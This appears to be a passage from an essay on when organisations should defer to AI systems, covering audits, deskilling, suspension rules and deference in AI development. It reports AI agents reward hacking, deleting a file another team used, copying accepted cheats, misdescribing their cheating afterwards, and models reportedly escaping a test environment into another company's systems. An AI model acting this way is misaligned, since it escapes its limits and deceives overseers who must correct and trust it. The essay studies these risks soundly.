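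They may also lose the skill to do the work unaided. The evidence on this is limited and mixed. A review of AI in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study that measured this loss directly. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. In examinations without the software, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season might explain the fall.

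A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors found more while they had the software, but showed no lasting gain or loss of skill after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The trial can't rule out a sizeable loss, however, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

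In both studies, the doctors kept examining the screen themselves while the software was on. People who follow a strict deference policy may get no practice, so they could lose more skill than these doctors did.

Deferring to a system can erode reviewers' skill and so make the case for deferring look stronger. Suppose the system's accuracy falls from 94% to 90%, so that deferring loses 10 units a case. With skilled reviewers, full review would lose only 8, and the organisation should stop deferring. But if years of deference have reduced the reviewers' accuracy from 97% to 91%, full review loses 14 units, and the organisation does better to keep deferring to a system it would once have rejected.

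To prevent this, an organisation can hold back the system's answer in a random 5% of cases and have staff review those cases in full. Each reviewed case loses 2 units more than deferring would, which is an average of 0.1 units across all cases. In return, staff get some practice and the organisation learns how well they would do without the system. Whether 5% is enough practice depends on the job. Where holding back the answer would be too dangerous, staff can practise on recordings or simulators, although those are a weaker test of real performance.

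### Errors that nobody sees

When staff decide cases themselves, they sometimes disagree, and their disagreements reveal some mistakes. If everyone follows the system, an organisation may hear only about mistakes that lead to complaints, which are a biased sample. A caller who waits too long for an ambulance may complain, while someone who gets one needlessly probably won't.

Some mistakes, such as turning down a good job applicant, leave no evidence. If the supplier retrains the system on records of people who were hired, those records can't show that the rejection was wrong, and the next version may make the same mistake.

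An organisation has to choose some cases at random, including ones where the system is confident, and find out the right answer. Checking only the cases that the system flags as doubtful misses its confident mistakes. Auditors should reach their own conclusions before they see the system's, since people who see an answer first tend to agree with it.

A random audit estimates how often the system is wrong, but not what staff would have done instead. An organisation needs to know both to judge whether deferring is still the best policy, which is another reason to have staff decide some cases without the system.

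### How quickly does an audit detect a problem?

Suppose again that the system's error rate rises from 6% to 10%. If an organisation audits 400 random cases, it should expect 24 errors at the old rate and 40 at the new one. The actual number will vary by chance, so the organisation needs to choose how many errors will set off an alarm. For an alarm at 33 errors or more, the probability is

P(alarm) = Σ C(400, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>400−k</sup>, summed from k = 33 to 400

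where p is the true error rate and C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 400. The table compares this threshold with a lower and a higher one.

| Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm (true rate still 6%) | Chance of detecting the rise (true rate now 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.5% | 96.4% |
| 33 | 4.2% | 89.7% |
| 36 | 1.1% | 77.0% |

A threshold of 33 seems a reasonable compromise. A much smaller audit of 100 cases would detect the rise only 42% of the time at about the same rate of false alarms.

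If the organisation audits 5% of its cases, it needs 8,000 cases to collect 400 audits, which takes 80 days at 100 cases a day. Deferring now loses 10 units a case, so over those 8,000 cases the organisation loses 32,000 units more than it would have before the system got worse. Half of that extra loss is unavoidable, since full review would lose 8 units a case. The other 16,000 units, equal to the loss from 160 wrong decisions, are due to slow detection. About one time in ten, the audit will miss the rise and the organisation will have to wait for another batch.

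Auditing 20% of cases would cut the wait to 2,000 cases and the avoidable loss to 4,000 units. But at five minutes an audit and 100 cases a day, staff would spend 100 minutes a day on audits instead of 25. Varying the rate may be better. If the organisation audits all of the first 400 cases after an update, it can usually detect a bad update with an avoidable loss of 800 units. It can then return to 5%, which should be enough to detect slower changes.

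These calculations assume that auditors are always right. The reviewers in the worked example are wrong 3% of the time after five minutes. If their mistakes are independent of the system's and each case has two possible answers, they will disagree with the system in about 35 of 400 cases even when its error rate is still 6%. An alarm set at 33 disagreements would then give a false alarm more than 60% of the time. But audits don't hold up decisions, so auditors can take longer and use evidence that arrives later.

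### When should the policy stop?

An organisation should decide in advance what conditions will suspend the policy. Otherwise, suspending it will depend on the people who adopted it admitting that it is failing, probably while they are busy.

The simplest condition is an expiry date. The policy ends unless somebody renews it, so a neglected policy gets reviewed instead of running on for years. The review can also catch problems that nobody thought to monitor, but it may catch them late. If the system gets worse the day after an annual renewal, an organisation with 100 cases a day will defer in 36,500 cases before the next renewal, at an avoidable loss of 73,000 units.

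A version lock suspends the policy whenever the software changes, until someone tests the new version. It costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately, but it doesn't detect changes in cases or staff. It also depends on the supplier to announce updates, which is a problem if the software runs on the supplier's own computers. Aviation has no version lock on collision warnings and relies on testing before release.

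An error threshold, such as 33 errors in 400 audits, can detect a rise in errors whatever the cause, but it can require tens of thousands of cases when mistakes are rare. For rare disasters, acting on a single event makes more sense. For instance, if the software misses one cardiac arrest in a child, the emergency service could suspend the policy for children while it investigates.

Each condition also needs a fallback. These are the options in the worked example once the system is wrong in 10% of cases:

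| Policy after the alarm | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|
| Staff make snap judgments | 15.5 |
| Staff keep deferring | 10 |
| Staff follow the system but may override it | 9.5 |
| Staff review every case in full | 8 |

Switching the system off and leaving hurried staff to manage would be worse than doing nothing. Full review is best, but an organisation may not have enough reviewers ready. Automatically returning to a presumption that staff can override is easier to arrange at short notice. The figure of 9.5 depends on staff overriding the system as well as the perceptive person did, without losing time. If the extra thought takes more than 30 seconds a case on average, the presumption is no better than continuing to defer. The presumption is therefore a stopgap while somebody finds out what has gone wrong.

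### Does all this checking waste the time saved?

A policy would save no time if dispatchers had to ask during every call whether the software was still reliable. But an organisation can reconsider the policy between cases, in the kind of periodic review that Hatzistavrou allows even for good rules. In the worked example, auditing 5% of 100 cases takes 25 minutes and delays no decisions, while reviewing all of them takes 500 minutes and delays every one.

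Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, an organisation that audits twelve batches of 400 cases has about a 40% chance of at least one. It can respond to an alarm by auditing the next 400 cases in full before it changes the policy. If it changes the policy only when both audits find at least 33 errors, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.2% per batch, but the chance of detecting a real rise in the error rate to 10% also falls, to about 80%.

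Changing the policy too often can also confuse people, much as the incompatible updates confused the workers in Bansal and colleagues' study, so minor changes can wait for a scheduled review.

The conditions for suspending the policy must also be easy to apply. Staff can follow a rule to stop following the alerts if the screen shows a new version number by glancing at it at the start of a shift. If the rule were to stop when the software seems unreliable, they would have to deliberate during calls again.

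## Can such a policy cover AI systems whose work is hard to check?

Audits and error thresholds work only if somebody eventually finds out whether the system was right. An emergency service can check later whether the patient's heart had stopped. A company that asks a general AI model to spend weeks on a research problem, or to plan its five-year strategy, may wait years to find out whether the answer was good, or never find out. AI developers face an extreme version of this problem when they use their models to help build the next ones.

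### Why the usual evidence runs out

Long tasks produce very few results. If ten research projects in a row turn out well, the system could still be failing in up to 26% of such projects, by the same convention that puts the error rate at no more than 1% after 300 clean cases. In the worked example, deferring was better than full review only if the system was wrong in less than 8% of cases. Showing that would take 36 successes in a row, or three years at one project a month, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the system several times.

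A general AI model may also behave differently when it can tell a test from real work. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 10% of real tasks but never in tasks that look like tests. After 1,000 tests without a shortcut, the usual formula would put the upper limit on its shortcut rate at 0.3%. More tests of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Checking a random sample of real work would solve this for ambulance alerts, but checking a research project properly can take as long as doing it.

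If a model does most of the work of building its successor, the system that people defer to is largely changing itself. Suspending the policy until someone has tested the new version offers little protection if the old version designed the tests.

### The argument for deferring anyway

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 Redwood Research essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers may have to defer despite all this. As AI systems improve, organisations that make every decision themselves will fall behind those that don't. Eventually the systems will also be too capable for people to restrain if they turn out to be hostile. Greenblatt concludes that one of the main strategies for managing the risks of AI is to hand that job to AI systems.

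Greenblatt has in mind systems that would do virtually all the work of building more capable successors and making sure those successors pursue what people intend. The systems would also make strategic decisions and deal with outside dangers, such as rival AI projects. People would still decide long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth, and could still correct the systems. This comes close to leaving every decision to a system, and Herrmann and colleagues proved that doing so requires near-perfect agreement in values.

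For deference to such systems to go well, they must not be scheming, which means secretly working against the people who rely on them, and they must do good work on messy questions whose answers nobody can check. Greenblatt suggests aiming for systems with about as much ability and judgment as the top human experts in AI safety, but admits that nobody really knows what level is enough. The essay mostly assumes that separate work has already ruled out scheming and models that behave differently in tests, so anyone who uses its argument to justify deference has to deal with those two problems first.

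The first system wouldn't have to be perfect, because it could make its successors more trustworthy than itself. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points that would lead to this the "Basin of Good Deference". To illustrate with invented numbers how much this matters, suppose the first generation has a 5% chance of going badly wrong, and the risk for later generations then changes in one of three ways.

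| Risk with each new generation | Chance that ten generations all go well |
|---|---|
| Halves | 90% |
| Stays at 5% | 60% |
| Grows by a fifth | 24% |

The first generation is equally risky in all three rows, so a developer can learn almost nothing from a successful first handover about which row applies. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach. Greenblatt personally estimates the chance of success at perhaps more than 90%, given a good start and a lead of about a month over outside dangers. This estimate leaves out the chance of a bad start.

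### Why defer to a weaker system?

Greenblatt recommends deferring to systems only slightly above the minimum ability the job requires, rather than to the most capable system available. Weaker systems are less likely to be scheming, are easier for people to oversee, and would do less damage if somebody stole or misused them.

A stronger system would work faster, but Greenblatt expects people to need at least a few months to prepare a safe handover, whatever system they choose. Suppose that preparation takes three months and the work itself would take people 20 months. At 20 times human speed, a system would finish the work in one month, for a total of four months. At 500 times human speed, it would finish in just over a day, for a total of about three months. The 25-fold increase in speed shortens the whole process by only about a quarter. If the weaker system turned out to be too slow, it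 could study whether to hand over to a stronger one.

Developers can follow this advice only if they know roughly where the minimum is, and Greenblatt concedes that they may not. If the job turns out to require learning from scarce information as efficiently as top experts do, a system that could do it might quickly become far better than people at many other things by training on much more data. In that case, there might be no system that is only just good enough.

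Human experts disagree strongly about what to do about AI, and Greenblatt suggests that the systems could combine several ways of reasoning. One reader of the essay pointed out that the experts don't do this. Some help AI companies while others try to hinder them, each acting on their own view, and systems modelled on them might have the same bias. Greenblatt replied that expert-level judgment would probably still be enough, but accepted that companies may prefer their own way of reasoning. If so, a company could adjust a system until it agreed with management and then present the system's conclusions as independent advice.

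Another reader asked why developers couldn't build many of the tests now instead of in a rush later. The essay partly answers this. Greenblatt thinks early work on tests is probably worthwhile, but warns that the results may not carry over if the models used to develop the tests are scheming. Another suggestion was that people do most of the high-level planning in advance and defer mainly on carrying it out. This fits Greenblatt's view that developers can defer on some tasks before others, and that people can make the strategic choices until later systems are able to. However, a plan made in advance may not suit the situation that arises.

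### Is competition the right kind of time pressure?

Greenblatt describes rushed deference as hugely risky and says that more time would be highly preferable, but argues that deferring is probably the best option for developers who are in a great hurry and can't get more time. The case for deferring therefore depends heavily on whether the deadline is real.

Suppose developer A is slightly ahead of developer B, and whoever finishes first determines how things turn out. If A defers to its system now, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. If A spends three more months on testing and still finishes first, the chance is 4%. B is less careful, and if B gets there first the chance is 15%. Let p be the probability that B presses on while A waits. Then

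chance of catastrophe if A waits = 15% × p + 4% × (1 − p)

Waiting is better as long as p is below about 55%. Competition can therefore justify haste only if the rival is likely to press on and is more dangerous. If B's system were no riskier than A's, waiting would never increase the risk. Each developer may also believe that it is the careful one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

The only harm counted here is the chance of catastrophe. A developer that waits may also lose customers, but that loss falls mostly on its owners and can't justify exposing everyone else to a larger risk.

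OpenAI has shown that a developer can move some of its own deadlines. In August 2026 it paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. Its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and an upcoming model might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. This second pause followed another incident, in which a model gained limited access to the internet.

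The public could still use ChatGPT during the second pause, so OpenAI could stop its most advanced research without closing its business. But both pauses were responses to incidents, and the second lasted 11 days. They don't show that a developer could sustain a pause for the few months that Greenblatt thinks people would need to prepare for deference.

One developer's pause also doesn't stop its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, but that agreement might be difficult. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, argues for combining collective action by developers with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier.

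There is some evidence that rivals would also slow down. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic had paused non-essential training after similar incidents, and that its chief executive had called for a slower pace, with Altman's public support. Such statements should lower A's estimate of p, but perhaps not by much until someone can verify that the others have stopped.

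Competition is therefore like the dispatcher's queue of waiting calls. A developer acting alone may face real time pressure, but developers acting together, or the governments that regulate them, may be able to remove it. Competition gives these groups a weaker reason to defer, because they must weigh deferring now against agreeing to wait.

### Does a good record carry over to other tasks?

Recent tests of reward hacking suggest that a model's record on short tasks is a risky basis for trusting it on long tasks that an organisation can't check. Reward hacking, or cheating, means satisfying the checks on a task while violating its intent.

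Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, as Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. These are some of the results:

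| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from the same company differ widely, so a company's reputation is a poor substitute for testing the particular model. A good result on one test also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, but they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

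The figures are uncertain. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, and the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. More importantly for deference, the tests cover only tasks on which Gray Swan could tell whether the agent had cheated.

Cheating is hard to detect even in tests. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that researchers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable, and instead builds detectable opportunities to cheat into the tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor that may have missed some cases, so it treats its results as lower limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the institute's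 cybersecurity tests cheated. When researchers asked the models about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time, so asking a system whether it followed the rules evidently can't replace checking.

### When AI systems check each other

Several AI systems could also check each other's work, which Greenblatt mentions as a costly stopgap. This works best if the systems make independent mistakes, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that their mistakes may not be independent when agents can see each other's work.

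Vaid ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 AI agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty test that every correct program failed. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' programs, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

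Suppose three agents work on the same problem, and each has a 7% chance of cheating alone. If they work independently, the chance that all three cheat is 0.07³, or about 1 in 2,900. If the second and third agents see the cheats before theirs labelled as accepted, and each copies with probability 94%, the chance is 0.07 × 0.94², or about 1 in 16. A manager who took their agreement as strong confirmation would be badly misled. (The calculation combines rates from different experiments, so it shows the size of the effect only roughly.)

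Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. An audit that finds a mistake late may therefore have to deal with copies of it as well.

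Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams who had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. A record under one set of instructions may not predict behavior under another, even for the same model and the same kind of task.

These results have important limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But 84 cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3.6%, and Gray Swan found that the same model cheated in 4.1% of runs on other tasks. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier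 Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting.

When a fresh agent took over a new problem with only the previous agent's notes, whether the previous agent had seen an accepted cheat made little difference to whether the new one cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Organisations can therefore make AI checkers more independent by starting them afresh and hiding the other agents' answers, though this doesn't remove mistakes that the models share from their training. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have lasting effects if they entered the data used to train later models, which is the danger when a system helps to build its successor.

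### Which tasks could a policy cover?

Saving time is still a good reason to defer when a result is much easier to check than to produce, or when a mistake does little harm before somebody notices it. The table applies this to four kinds of work.

| Task | When people can find out whether the result is good | Does saving time justify deferring? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a mathematical proof that a computer can verify | Almost at once | Yes |
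| Choosing the next small experiment | When the experiment ends | Yes, if a wasted experiment costs little |
| Judging whether a successor is safe to rely on | Perhaps only after it has done harm | Not on present evidence |
| Choosing a strategy for several years | Late, and without seeing how the alternatives would have gone | Not on present evidence |

Someone who accepts a verified proof is trusting the program that checked it, and people can test that program separately. Automatic checks on other work can be faulty, as they were in Vaid's experiments. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has also passed tests that the agents can't see.

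The other two reasons for deferring don't currently apply to hard-to-check work. Without outcomes like those in the hiring and bail studies, nobody can tell whether managers who override an AI system's strategy are adding bias or removing it. People's lack of information about the task doesn't justify deferring either, because they also lack good evidence of how the system performs on such tasks.

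A careful written argument might partly make up for a missing record. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue certain kinds of advanced training run. It acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By contrast, an aircraft collision warning can give only a few different orders, and engineers can simulate them millions of times.

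Greenblatt's remaining argument, from necessity, is a version of the argument from saving time, with a guess in place of a measured error rate. Greenblatt would defer only when it seems better than the alternatives, and warns that deferring at that point may be extremely risky if time is running out. If waiting carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and deferring carries 10%, deferring is the better choice but still a terrible gamble. A developer that makes this argument should have to show that it tried to get more time, including by asking its rivals and governments to agree to a pause.
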